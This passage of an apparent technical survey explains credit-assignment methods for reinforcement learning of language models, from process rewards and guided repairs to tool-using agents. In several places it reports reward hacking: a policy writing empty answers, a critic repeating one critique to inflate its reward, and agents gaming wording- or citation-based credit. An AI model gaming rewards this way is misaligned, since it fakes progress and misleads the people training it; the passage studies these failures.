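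If a method adds up the step scores, a model can offset a bad step by writing many safe ones. PURE, a method that Zhang describes, uses the lowest score among the remaining steps instead, so adding safe steps doesn't help. But taking the minimum also makes it safer to write less. When Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest score with Qwen's model, the policy learned to write empty answers.

#### PRIME's implicit step rewards

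PRIME (2025) gets step rewards without any step labels. It trains a second language model, $\pi_\phi$, to tell right attempts from wrong ones, and scores a whole attempt by

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model and $\beta$ a constant. Training uses only the verifier's mark for the whole attempt. But the score is a sum over tokens, so each token's term can serve as its reward, and adding up the terms within a step gives a reward for the step.

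This is related to a theoretical result, cited by Zhang, that such ratios correspond to a form of action value in a model trained on preferences. In practice, the marks constrain only the total, so with limited data the second model can predict outcomes well and still attribute a failure to the wrong step. PRIME keeps updating this model on new attempts, which makes it harder to exploit than a fixed one, but the method requires training and running another language model.

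In the CIPO experiments, PRIME beat the best GRPO run by the equivalent of about one problem on each of the two AIME exams. This suggests that implicit rewards can help on hard problems, though a difference this small could be due to chance.

#### Judges that explain their scores

CAPO (2025) uses a language model as the judge. According to Zhang, the judge critiques each step, and the algorithm converts the critiques into step rewards. This requires no restarts or specially trained reward model. The judge can be the same model that wrote the attempt, but then it may systematically overrate its own steps.

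Using a language model as a judge makes training slower and more expensive. Son, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 7,000 mathematics problems. Training took almost 22 hours and cost $43 in fees when a language model judged whole attempts. Their own method, which rewards correct attempts for resembling the others in the group, took a little over 11 hours, about the same as GRPO. A judge that critiques every step would probably cost more than one that judges whole attempts.

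The judge helped little in that experiment. The model averaged 51.8% on five mathematics tests, compared with 49.5% for GRPO in a matching run. But GRPO averaged 51.6% over three runs, including that one, so the apparent gain could easily be noise.

Rewarding a judge for writing better critiques gives it another reward to exploit. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewarded a model for writing critiques similar to human ones. Late in training, the model learned to repeat the same critique many times. Its reward for the critiques kept rising, while its reward for reaching the right verdict fell.

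Judges do have one advantage over restarts, which is that they can flag a flawed step even when it doesn't reduce the chance of a right answer. Son and colleagues examined 100 problems that all four of their models had solved, and found that 32% of the GRPO model's solutions contained uncorrected errors or didn't support the answer. Restarts might not penalize many of those flawed steps. When GPT-6.1 Sol classified the same models' solutions as valid, self-corrected or unsound, it agreed with the human labels 79% of the time. That is enough to find many flaws, but a model trained on such judgements would also receive many wrong ones.

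## Repairing the first wrong step and training on the repair

Identifying the wrong step in an attempt doesn't provide the correct one. When the model almost never solves a problem, penalising the wrong step usually just leads to another mistake. Restarting just before the error usually does too, which is why most of the restarts in the experiments of Samanta and colleagues gave no signal. Several methods therefore give the model a better continuation. The model can rarely find one unaided on the hardest problems, so these methods use outside information, most often a reference solution.

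### Intervention Training

In Intervention Training (InT), which Yang and colleagues introduced in January 2026, the same model makes an attempt, looks for its first error and writes a correction:

1. The model attempts a problem and fails. The software numbers the steps of the attempt.
2. The model reads the problem, the reference solution and the failed attempt. It checks each step and names the first critical error, meaning a false statement or faulty inference that the attempt never corrects.
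3. The model writes a single step, called an intervention, to replace the wrong one.
4. The software deletes the wrong step and everything after it, then adds the replacement. The model writes 32 continuations, and the software keeps the repair only if at least one of them reaches the right answer.
5. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to write the opening of its old attempt followed by the replacement. Ordinary GRPO training comes next.

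The method relies on comparing solutions being easier than finding them. A model that can't solve a problem may still notice where its attempt departs from a correct solution.

In one of the paper's examples, the model had to find the smallest possible number of different blocks of 2,025 consecutive terms in an infinite sequence of integers that never settles into a repeating pattern. It answered "infinitely many", based on the incorrect step that a sequence with finitely many such blocks must eventually repeat. In its replacement step, the model proposed a sequence of 0s and 1s and mentioned the Fibonacci word, a non-repeating sequence with exactly $k+1$ different blocks of length $k$.

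The right answer is 2,026, so this step nearly reveals it. The instructions forbid stating the exact answer, and Yang and colleagues discarded replacements that did. But the instructions also tell the model to include any key insight needed to solve the problem. At least in this example, the replacement is more a strong hint that fits the failed attempt than a local correction.

### How much a replacement step helps

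To test the replacements before any training, Yang and colleagues used 334 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts. The model continued from different points:

| Starting point | Problems solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 40 | 0.098% |
| The attempt up to just before the error | 31 | 0.073% |
| The same, plus the wrong step | 29 | 0.071% |
| The same, plus a replacement written without the reference solution | 47 | 0.171% |
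| The same, plus a replacement written with it | 80 | 1.56% |
| The same, plus a larger model's replacement written with it | 101 | 2.87% |

In the last three rows, the replacement takes the place of the wrong step. Deleting the wrong step made almost no difference, but replacing it raised the success rate about 22-fold. Still, 254 of the 334 problems remained unsolved.

Surprisingly, fresh starts succeeded more often than attempts that continued from a supposedly correct opening. The difference may be chance. The paper reports 32 attempts per problem, but the success rates only make sense with about 128. That would mean roughly 42 successes from fresh starts and 31 from the openings, a gap of only 1.3 standard errors. Still, a correct opening should have helped, and there is no sign that it did.

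There are a few possible reasons. The model may have named the wrong step, leaving an earlier error in the opening. The opening could also have been correct but committed the model to an approach it couldn't finish. Finally, all continuations of an attempt share one opening, while fresh starts try many.

An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests that finding the error accurately matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro located the errors that a 1.7-billion-parameter model made on 235 other problems. The model solved 98 of these when it started afresh, 120 when it continued from just before the error, and 145 when it continued from Gemini's replacement step. This experiment used different problems and a different model, so better error-finding may not be the whole explanation.

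Most of the benefit in the main test came from the reference solution. The model's replacements solved 40 more problems than fresh starts did when it had the reference, but only seven more when it didn't. InT is therefore self-correction only in the sense that the model writes the correction itself.

### What to train on

For a failed attempt whose first wrong step is number $t^*$, with replacement $\tilde y$, the fine-tuning loss is

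$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InT}} = -\sum_{t<t^*} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;-\; \log \pi_\theta(\tilde y \mid x, y_{<t^*})$$

where $y_t$ is now a whole step. The loss contains no penalty for the wrong step, but making the replacement more likely leaves less probability for the alternatives at that point. The opening becomes more likely too, whereas GRPO would have penalised it in any group with a success. InT still treats the whole opening alike, so it also reinforces any detours there.

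Yang and colleagues compared several versions on 235 problems:

| Text used for fine-tuning | Problems solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opening and replacement, successful repairs only | 202 | 7.71% |
| Opening and replacement, all repairs | 196 | 5.06% |
| Replacement only | 162 | 2.87% |
| Opening, replacement and the rest of the solution | 111 | 2.31% |

Training on the opening helps because the replacement only makes sense after that opening. A model that starts differently may make a different mistake that the learned correction doesn't fix.

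The large drop from including the rest of the solution is harder to explain. It appeared after fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning began, so it can't be caused by the narrower exploration during reinforcement learning that Yang and colleagues attribute to copying complete solutions. Length may be part of the reason. Replacements are usually under 200 tokens and full attempts average nearly 7,000, so the ending probably outweighed the correction. Some endings may also have reached the right answer by luck.

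### Results after reinforcement learning

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on repairs for 1,076 problems and then ran 400 steps of GRPO. They tested it on four sets of competition problems, two of which they scored by pass@8:

| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | HMMT, November 2025 | AMO-Bench, pass@8 | Apex Shortlist, pass@8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | 41.6 | 26.2 | 20.8 | 25.1 |
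| GRPO only | 23.5 | 46.5 | 35.2 | 22.7 | 32.0 |
| GRPO with hints | 16.9 | 47.3 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 29.9 |
| Reference solutions, then GRPO | 11.6 | 27.5 | 25.2 | 20.5 | 21.2 |
| Rewritten full solutions, then GRPO | 15.5 | 38.7 | 36.7 | 23.9 | 28.7 |
| InT, then GRPO | 25.6 | 49.8 | 36.2 | 28.2 | 34.9 |

The headline result is a gain of nearly 14 points on 40 olympiad-level questions with easily checked answers, which Yang and colleagues selected from IMO-AnswerBench. GRPO alone produced 11.8 of those points, and InT added 2.2, less than one of the 40 problems is worth. GRPO alone also slightly outscored gpt-oss-20b, a larger model that the abstract says InT beats.

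InT scores 5.5 points higher than GRPO alone in the paper's averages, but these include the score on the training problems. On the four tests, the lead is 3.0 points, and nearly half of it comes from Apex Shortlist. The gain is modest, and the comparison leaves out the computation used to find and check the repairs.

Fine-tuning on the reference solutions left the model worse than no training at all, even after GRPO. People write solutions briefly and in a style the model rarely produces. Learning to copy them raised the model's entropy, which Yang and colleagues say makes later attempts too random. Repaired attempts are mostly the model's own text, so training on them changes the model much less.

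### Hints from the reference solution

A reference solution can also serve as a hint in the prompt. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) adds the opening of a human-written solution to each hard problem and runs reinforcement learning on both the original and hinted versions. The model learns only from its own continuations, not from the hint's text. Qu and colleagues think the skills carry over to the original problems because a model that reconsiders its approach reaches similar points with and without the hint.

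When Qu and colleagues mixed in easier practice problems, the model improved quickly on those but solved fewer of the hard problems than when it trained on the hard ones alone. With hints, it solved about 13% more of the hard problems than with any of the mixtures they tried.

A hint may not help until it contains the crucial idea. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) gave a model progressively longer openings of solutions to five problems. The model's accuracy stayed near zero until the opening reached a key point, then jumped.

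Yang and colleagues report that replacement steps work better than hints, but their test favours replacements because it used 176 problems that the model had already failed in 16 attempts with a hint. The model solved 11 of them with hints, 18 with replacements, and 25 with both. The combined result is more informative because it suggests that a hint at the start and a correction in the middle help in different ways.

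Training with hints in the prompt can also make the model depend on them. *Teach to Learn* (2026) warns that the updates may favour solving with a hint over solving without one. *Beacon* (2026) asks Gemini 3.1 Pro for hints when every attempt fails, but removes them from the input before updating the model.

### When a guided second try pays off

Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization (RGPO), by Phan and colleagues, also removes the hint before training, and it adjusts the hint's length to the problem. It divides the reference solution into equal parts and reveals none at first. After each pass through the data, it reveals one more part if every unaided attempt failed and one fewer if any succeeded. With four unaided attempts, the hint tends to shrink once the pass rate exceeds 16%.

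The prompt for the second try contains the hint, a failed attempt and its marks. If the new answer scores higher than all the unaided attempts, the model learns to produce it from the original problem alone.

Suppose an unaided attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and a guided one with probability $s$. If the model makes $m$ unaided attempts and $n$ guided ones, they all fail with probability $(1-p)^m(1-s)^n$, compared with $(1-p)^{m+n}$ if every attempt were unaided. Phan and colleagues conclude that guidance is worthwhile only if $s > p$. If $p$ is 1% and $s$ is 10%, guiding four of eight attempts raises the chance of at least one success from 8% to 37%.

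Some kinds of help fail this condition, even though it looks trivial. Liufu and colleagues trained a bug-fixing agent with GRPO, and it repaired fewer of its failures when it saw the failed patch and test results than when it started over. In Yang and colleagues' main test, continuing from just before the error also succeeded less often than starting over.

Finding a right answer doesn't guarantee that the model learns from it. Let $\Delta L$ be the improvement in the model's average log-probability of the guided answers after training. Let $D_0$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between those answers and the model's own unaided successes before training. Phan and colleagues prove that

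$$\log \frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}} \geq \Delta L - D_0$$

If the guided answers depend on an idea the model would almost never produce on its own, $D_0$ is large and the guarantee may be useless.

A simulation shows why the software should check guided answers. The reference solutions contained systematic errors in three of eight kinds of difficult decision. RGPO reached 99.5% accuracy on new hard problems, but 12.8% when it kept every guided answer. When it always revealed the full reference, including the answer, accuracy on new problems fell to 1%, no better than guessing. The simulation favors RGPO because the same eight decisions recur in all the hard problems.

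On real mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 26.8% across four tests when trained with RGPO, 21.8% with the best competing method and 19.7% with GRPO. The GRPO baseline looks weak because it scored 44.0% on MATH-500, while Feng and colleagues trained the same model with GRPO on different data and reached 67.1% on MATH.

Better formatting may also explain part of RGPO's gain. In one of the paper's three examples, the model had already found the right answer, 36, but hadn't put it in a box. On its second try, it added the box and kept much of its unsound reasoning.

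### A stronger model writes the ending

*Recycling Failures* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCOPE, which gets the better continuation from a stronger model. A process reward model scores the steps of each failed attempt. SCOPE then selects a failure of typical length with a long, sound opening and cuts it before the first step that scores 0.5 or less. DeepSeek-R1 writes the rest, and SCOPE adds the repaired attempt to the GRPO group. If it is the only success in a group of eight, it gets an advantage of +2.65, so training rewards the opening kept from the failed attempt instead of penalising it.

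SCOPE applies the usual GRPO update to the opening. For the ending, it multiplies each token's contribution by $p/(p+1)$, where $p$ is the token's probability under the model in training. A token with a probability of 50% gets a weight of 0.33, and one with a probability of 1% gets 0.01. This limits the disruption from unfamiliar text, but the model also learns least from the steps it gives the lowest probability, which may include the most important one.

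Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 46.6% on six mathematics tests when trained with SCOPE and 39.2% with ordinary reinforcement learning. When the weaker Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote the endings, the average was 44.6%. Using the process reward model's scores directly as rewards gave an average of 37.7%, so in this experiment the scores were useful for locating errors but not as rewards.

Replacing whole attempts gave 43.4%. The paper lists identical scores for LUFFY, a separate method that trains on another model's solutions. The gap seems to show the value of keeping the model's own opening, but other differences between the two methods may also contribute.

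SCOPE and InT train on the endings of solutions differently, which may explain why SCOPE's success with complete solutions seems to contradict InT's ablation. InT's fine-tuning copied whole endings with no other attempts for comparison. SCOPE gives unlikely tokens little weight and trains on the model's ordinary attempts at the same time.

A teacher can also correct an attempt while it is in progress. *MiRL* (2026) trains agents to work in a computer terminal. Whenever a checking model flags a step, a teacher replaces it, and the run continues from there to reveal later errors as well.

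### Editing a failed attempt towards the known answer

Guo, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LatentRevise*, use only the final answer, which the verifier needs anyway. Their method changes the numbers that represent a failed attempt inside the model. A language model converts each input token into a list of numbers called an embedding. LatentRevise takes the first 80% of a failed attempt and adjusts its embeddings, with the model's parameters frozen, to minimise

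$$\log P(\text{failed ending}) \;-\; \log P(\text{right answer}) \;-\; 0.1\,\log P(\text{original opening})$$

The first term steers the model away from its old ending, the second towards the known answer, and the third keeps the text fluent. Each of ten updates mixes a little of some real token's embedding into each position:

$$E \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,E + \gamma\, v^*$$

Here $v^*$ is the token embedding predicted to reduce the loss the most, and $\gamma$ starts at 0.1 and shrinks. The model then writes a new ending from the altered opening. If the ending is correct, the software converts each altered embedding back into the best-matching token and adds the result to the GRPO group.

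This recovered at least one right answer for about 40% of the problems on which every attempt had failed. The new endings often contained phrases such as "wait, let me reconsider". This may be because at least 66% of each original embedding remains after ten updates with the published settings, so many positions probably turn back into their original tokens. The training text would then be a mistaken opening followed by a recovery, which could teach the model to correct itself but would also reinforce the mistake.

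Using the right answer matters far more than avoiding the failed ending. After training on the hard problems, the smaller model's average pass@32 was 53.5% with both terms, 50.5% without the term for the failed ending, and 39.6% without the term for the right answer. When the updates could move the embeddings anywhere, pass@32 fell to 26.1%, probably because the optimiser could encode the answer in embeddings that don't correspond to text.

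These are averages over four tests after training only on problems that each model had failed 32 times:

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B, pass@1 | Qwen2.5-1.5B, pass@32 | Qwen3-8B, pass@1 | Qwen3-8B, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 46.7 | 18.2 | 64.4 |
| GRPO, 8 attempts | 14.6 | 44.8 | 19.4 | 62.8 |
| GRPO, 16 attempts | 17.7 | 50.7 | 21.0 | 58.9 |
| GRPO with LatentRevise | 18.1 | 53.5 | 22.6 | 65.1 |

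LatentRevise beats GRPO with 16 attempts by only 0.4 and 1.6 points at pass@1, but for the smaller model it needed 7.2 hours of training instead of 9.6. So even the final answer alone seems somewhat more useful for guiding the model than for grading its attempts.

### Do the repairs help on other problems?

The methods need different information and train on different text:

| Method | Outside information | Text the model learns to write |
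|---|---|---|
| InT | Reference solution | Its own opening and one replacement step |
| POPE | Opening of a reference solution | Its own continuation of the hint |
| RGPO | Part or all of a reference solution | Its own new solution |
| SCOPE | A stronger model and a process reward model | Its own opening and the stronger model's ending |
| LatentRevise | Final answer | An altered opening and its own new ending |

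All of these methods can turn some all-failed groups into useful training data. It is less clear how much the model learns beyond the problems it was helped with. InT raised the score on its training problems to 28.8%, compared with 13.5% for GRPO alone, but its lead on the four tests was only 3.0 points.

Two other studies found a similar pattern. In *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026), models given hints learned their training problems in 60 to 70 steps, while ordinary GRPO took 170. When compared at the same success rate on those problems, the hinted models did about as well as the GRPO models on close variants but worse on more distant ones. In *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), adding correct, hint-assisted solutions to failed groups raised the share of those problems that the model solved from 12% to 59%, but did not improve results on similar problems or on a separate test set.

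The benefit of training on a repair may depend on whether it teaches a habit that helps with many problems, such as testing a conjecture on small cases, or knowledge that helps with very few, such as knowing about the Fibonacci word. InT may teach some widely useful habits. After fine-tuning, the model also gave higher probability to suitable replacement steps on problems it hadn't trained on. On one unseen olympiad problem, the trained and untrained models began with the same wrong formula, but only the trained one reconsidered it after checking the case $n = 3$ and then found the right formula. The paper gives only two such examples, so it's unclear how common the habit became.

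## Failed attempts by agents that use tools

Most of the repairs in the last section depend on a reference solution or a stronger model. Agents that use tools have another source of information about their mistakes, because each action produces a response, such as a program's output, a crash, or the documents a search returns. Even a failed attempt therefore contains steps whose results the software can check.

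An agent's attempt is a series of turns. In each turn, the model writes its reasoning and an action, and the environment (the tool, website or simulation) responds. Training leaves the responses out of the loss because the model didn't write them, but they stay in its context and affect what it does next. According to Zhang, simulated household and shopping tasks typically take 5 to 20 turns, while fixing bugs in real software typically takes 20 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more.

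### When a successful retry gets the blame

Suppose an agent with a Python tool has to count the whole numbers below 1,000 that are divisible by 7 but not by 5. The right answer is 114.

1. Its first program crashes because of a misspelt variable name.
2. It corrects the name, and the new program prints 142 multiples of 7 and 28 multiples of 35.
3. It adds the two numbers instead of subtracting them, and answers 170.

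If six of the eight attempts in the group are right, GRPO gives every token the agent wrote in this failed attempt an advantage of −1.73. The corrected program therefore gets the same penalty as the misspelt name and the wrong addition. Search agents' good first queries are also penalized when the attempt fails, and this contributed to the collapse described earlier.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (November 2026) measured how these penalties add up. It used turn-level GRPO, a common variant for agents that counts each attempt's reward once per turn when computing the mean and standard deviation. Suppose the six right attempts each make one call before answering, and the two wrong ones each make two. The right attempts supply 12 of the 18 turns, so their advantage is +0.707 and that of the wrong ones is −1.414. If each call is 60 tokens, the advantages of all the call tokens add up to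 $360 \times 0.707 - 240 \times 1.414 \approx -85$, which is negative even though three-quarters of the attempts succeeded.

In general, the total credit on call tokens, divided by the number of tokens in the group, is

$$C_{\text{tool}} = \frac{M\sigma}{N}\left(\bar m^{+} - \bar m^{-}\right)$$

where $M$ is the number of turns, $N$ the number of tokens, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards, and $\bar m^{+}$ and $\bar m^{-}$ the average numbers of call tokens per turn in right and wrong attempts. In the example these averages are 30 and 40. Retries push the total down because they add calls to an attempt that still has only one answering turn.

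The study trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on competition mathematics for 500 steps. By the end, the model made another call straight after 89.4% of failed first calls, but after only 11.9% of successful ones. Retries were also more common in attempts that ended in a wrong answer:

| Model and task | Retry rate in wrong attempts | Retry rate in right attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 31.4% | 12.1% |
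| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 60.6% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 36.8% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, mathematics | 88.7% | 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, programming | 77.0% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, online shopping | 85.3% | 78.1% |

These figures show that retries receive a disproportionate share of penalties, but not that retrying does harm, since hard problems could cause both the crashes and the wrong answers.

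The 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy peaked at 39.0% at step 200 and fell to 26.6% by step 500, below the 35% of a reference model without tools. On average, 69% of tool calls ran successfully in the first 200 steps and 48% afterwards. Total credit on tool-call tokens was negative in 80.8% of batches.

A negative total doesn't necessarily make the model call tools less often. Once a call has begun, every possible next token belongs to it, so shifting all their advantages by the same amount works like changing the baseline and leaves the average update the same. The model chooses between calling the tool and doing something else only at the token that opens the call. This fits the data, in which the share of attempts that used the tool rose from 68% to 72% while the calls got worse. Constant penalties tend to make a model's output more random, which could easily cause more errors in a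 program.

The 80.8% figure also depends on how the calculation weights attempts. If every attempt counts equally, whatever its length, total credit is negative in only 8.2% of batches. The study therefore concludes that weighting tokens equally amplifies the problem. But the exact policy gradient also weights tokens equally, and weighting attempts equally brings back the original GRPO's smaller per-token penalty for long failures.

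### Balancing the total

The study's correction, Transition-Aware Credit Assignment (TACA), makes three additions to turn-level GRPO:

- If the average advantage $\bar A$ of a group's call tokens is negative, TACA adds $b = -\bar A$ to each of them, which brings the average to zero.
- It compares the average reward of attempts that used a tool with that of attempts that didn't. The difference raises or lowers the advantage of the tokens that open a call, and does the opposite to those that open a direct answer.
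- It stores calls from right attempts and keeps training the model to reproduce them.

In the counting example, $\bar A$ is −0.14, so the penalty on the successful retry shrinks only from −1.41 to −1.27, and the penalty on the crashed call shrinks by the same amount. TACA corrects the overall balance but doesn't separate good calls from bad ones, because none of its formulas uses a call's result. When every attempt fails, only the stored calls provide a signal.

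Accuracy still improved. These are averages over six mathematics tests:

| Model | GRPO without tools | Turn-level GRPO | TACA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 28.3 | 28.6 | 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 36.4 | 39.9 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | – | 42.6 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | – | 13.6 | 15.2 |

Removing any one of the three additions lowered the smallest Qwen model's score by about 3 points. Its average programming score rose from 42.0 to 53.7, but more than half of that gain came from one source of problems. The score there went from exactly 25 to exactly 50, which suggests a very small test. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, its success rate rose from 56.8% to 67.2%. Other papers report 71.4% for ordinary GRPO with the same model, so the baseline here looks weak.

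### Scoring changes in the environment

Transition-wise Rubric Credit Assignment (*TRCA*, August 2026) uses the results of actions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested it on WebShop and on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating an object and putting it away. Early in training, 96.5% of a small model's attempts at these household tasks failed, and 85.6% of groups of attempts included no success. Human annotators and a language model nevertheless judged that 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts gave a useful signal.

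That percentage is based on a loose standard, because it counts any action that the environment could carry out. TRCA itself doesn't reward an action for meeting that standard alone. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, warns of a related risk. The step-level signals used to train agents and those used to evaluate them may be based on the same mistaken assumptions about progress.

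Before training, GPT-5.6 Sol writes 15 yes-or-no rules for each environment. Five detect new evidence, such as the location of an object the task requires. Another five detect completed operations, such as picking it up, and five detect invalid actions. Ordinary software fills in the details of each task and applies the rules to what the agent could observe before and after its action. The reward for turn $t$ is

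$$r_t = (1-\lambda)\, r_t^{\text{F}} + \lambda\, r_t^{\text{B}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.8$$

The first part, $r_t^{\text{F}}$, adds points for every evidence or operation rule the action meets and subtracts points for invalid actions. The second part, $r_t^{\text{B}}$, counts only the rules that the agent meets for the first time in the attempt. If each rule is worth 0.2 points, finding the object earns 0.20, meeting the same rule again earns 0.04, and an invalid action loses 0.04.

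TRCA adds up these rewards and the final mark from turn $t$ to the end of the attempt, discounting later ones, to get a return $R_t$. It then compares $R_t$ with the returns of turns taken in similar situations elsewhere in the group:

$$A_t = A_{\text{attempt}} + \frac{R_t - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

The first term is GRPO's usual advantage. It is zero when every attempt fails, but the second term still distinguishes useful turns from useless ones. When a group contains both successes and failures, the first term penalizes even a successful retry within a failed attempt, though the retry's turn-level credit can outweigh that penalty. A turn with no counterpart in the group gets no turn-level credit.

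These are success rates, averaged over three random seeds. GraphGPO infers the value of a turn from how it connects to successful attempts.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.9 | 71.4 | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| GraphGPO | 91.7 | 75.5 | 93.3 | 80.3 |
| TRCA | 92.0 | 78.4 | 94.5 | 83.8 |

TRCA beats GRPO by 7 to 14 points, but on ALFWorld it barely beats a method that needs successful attempts. Its advantage should be greatest early in training, when successful attempts are rare. On tasks involving two objects, the smaller model reached 69.2% after 3,840 attempts with TRCA, compared with 46.7% after 6,400 attempts with GRPO.

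Training with these rules can go wrong because they are based on whether a step looks relevant, without reference to the right answer. A search can return a false passage that still meets an evidence rule. The first-time rewards also depend only on which rules the agent meets, so an attempt that meets them all and then fails earns as many of these points as one that succeeds.

### Immediate feedback and repeated failures

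Environmental Feedback-based Credit Assignment (EFCA), also from August 2026, needs only the wording of the environment's responses. Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Environmental Feedback*, combine signals over three timescales:

- The immediate signal $c^{\text{fb}}_t$ is −1 for responses such as "Nothing happens", +1 for responses such as "You pick up", and 0 otherwise.
- The medium-term signal $c^{\text{hist}}_t$ is −1 if the last $K$ responses were all negative, a smaller penalty if none was positive, and 0 otherwise.
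- The long-term signal is the ordinary return $R_t$, the discounted sum of rewards from that turn on.

The first two determine a weight that multiplies the third:

$$\tilde R_t = w_t R_t, \qquad w_t = \text{clip}\big(1 + \lambda(\alpha\, c^{\text{fb}}_t + \beta\, c^{\text{hist}}_t),\; w_{\min},\; w_{\max}\big)$$

With $\lambda = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 1.5$, a turn with a positive response has a weight of 1.6, and one with a negative response has a weight of 0.4 (ignoring the clip and the history). In a successful attempt, EFCA therefore gives a crashed call a quarter of the credit of a working one. But if the only reward is for finishing the task, every return in a failed attempt is zero, so good turns there get no credit. If the environment deducts points along the way and the return is negative, EFCA penalizes a working call more than a crashed one.

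With EFCA, the smaller model had a success rate of 95.3% on ALFWorld and 75.9% on WebShop, compared with 77.9% and 71.4% with GRPO. The larger model had a success rate of 96.0% on ALFWorld and 78.9% on WebShop with EFCA, compared with 83.3% and 75.0% with GRPO. Huo and colleagues took the GRPO scores from another paper, and the GRPO scores in the TRCA comparison match them, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gains over GRPO for both EFCA and TRCA.

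A better comparison is with the same turn-level method without the weights, which scored 92.0% on ALFWorld with the smaller model. Using only the immediate signal gave 91.0%, and using only the history gave 91.4%, so neither helped alone. The score went up and down as $\alpha$ increased (94.9%, 93.0%, 95.3% and 94.3%), and the main reported result is the highest of these. An improvement of about 2 points seems more likely than the reported 3.3.

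Wording is also a crude guide to progress. "You open" counts as positive, so an agent can raise its weights by opening cupboards unrelated to the task.

### Comparing the agent's own summaries

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues at Meta, October 2026) is designed for longer attempts. The researchers trained agents to answer difficult questions by searching a collection of documents, with up to 100 turns per attempt. When the text in the agent's context reaches about 16,000 tokens, the agent replaces it with a summary and cites the few turns it considers decisive. It cites turns again at the end of the attempt.

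The software then compares the citations across the 16 attempts in a group. Two searches match if they returned largely the same documents, and two page openings match if they opened the same page. The advantage of a turn is $A_t = w_t A$, where $A$ is GRPO's advantage for the attempt and $w_t$ depends on which attempts cite a matching turn:

| Turn | Weight in a right attempt | Weight in a wrong attempt |
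|---|---|---|
| Not cited | 1 | 1 |
| Cited by at least two right attempts and no wrong ones | 2.5 | – |
| Cited by both right and wrong attempts | 1 | 1 |
| Cited by at least two wrong attempts and no right ones | – | 1.5, falling to 1 during training |
| Cited, other cases | 1.5 | 1 |

If four of the 16 attempts are right, a search that only right attempts cite can get a weighted advantage of $2.5 \times 1.73 = +4.33$, and one that only wrong attempts cite can get $1.5 \times (-0.58) = -0.87$. No weight is below 1, so a useful turn in a failed attempt gets at least the full penalty. If every attempt fails, the weights have no effect because they multiply zero.

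On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that require many searches, Self-Credit did much better than GRPO:

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.7 | 33.3 |
| Summaries without turn-level credit | 32.1 | 36.9 |
| Self-Credit | 40.6 | 47.0 |

About a third of the smaller model's gain and a quarter of the larger one's came from letting the agent summarise. The test has only 83 questions, so each is worth 1.2 points, but the gains are much larger than the spread between the three seeds. A smaller Gemma model also improved, from 34.3% to 39.2% on GAIA's research tasks and from 11.3% to 16.7% on xBench-DeepSearch.

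The extra penalty for repeated failures was essential. Without it, the larger model scored 34.9%, less than the 41.0% it reached with no comparison between attempts. The smaller model, also trained without the penalty, searched excessively and often didn't commit to an answer, probably because it was over-optimising for the extra credit on cited turns.

An agent could try to earn more credit by citing every turn, and the comparison between attempts only partly limits this. The method also assumes that turns contribute independently, but opening a page depends on the search that found it.

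Chance can also distort the comparison on hard questions. Suppose that 14 of 16 attempts fail, and that each attempt has a 30% chance of citing a certain harmless search, whether it succeeds or fails. The search then has a 47% chance of triggering the extra penalty, which applies when at least two failed attempts and no successful ones cite it, and a less than 1% chance of earning the largest bonus.

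### What the environment can and can't check

An agent that uses tools gets immediate feedback when something crashes and can correct the mistake within the same attempt. In pure reasoning, there is no outside feedback until the final answer is graded, so locating a mistake such as a dropped minus sign takes restarts, a judge or a reference solution. The training software can also use the feedback from tools without generating anything further, even when every attempt in the group fails. TRCA uses this feedback most directly, but the hindsight methods described earlier can also score an action using its result.

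Zhang nevertheless argues that intermediate steps can often be checked in mathematics but rarely for agents. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a check. An environment can show that an action ran, but not that it was worth taking, whereas a judge can often tell whether one line of algebra follows from the last. In the counting example, the environment reported the misspelt name, which did no lasting harm, but not the wrong addition, because the agent did that in its own text.

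Restarts are harder for agents as well. A web page may have changed since the agent visited it, and the same call may work once and time out the next time. A sound action can therefore look bad through bad luck. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *FACT*, address this for video-editing agents by restoring a saved project, trying different actions from it and comparing the finished videos. They split the change in expected quality after an action into two parts:

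$$V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) = \big[Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t)\big] + \big[V(s_{t+1}) - Q(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

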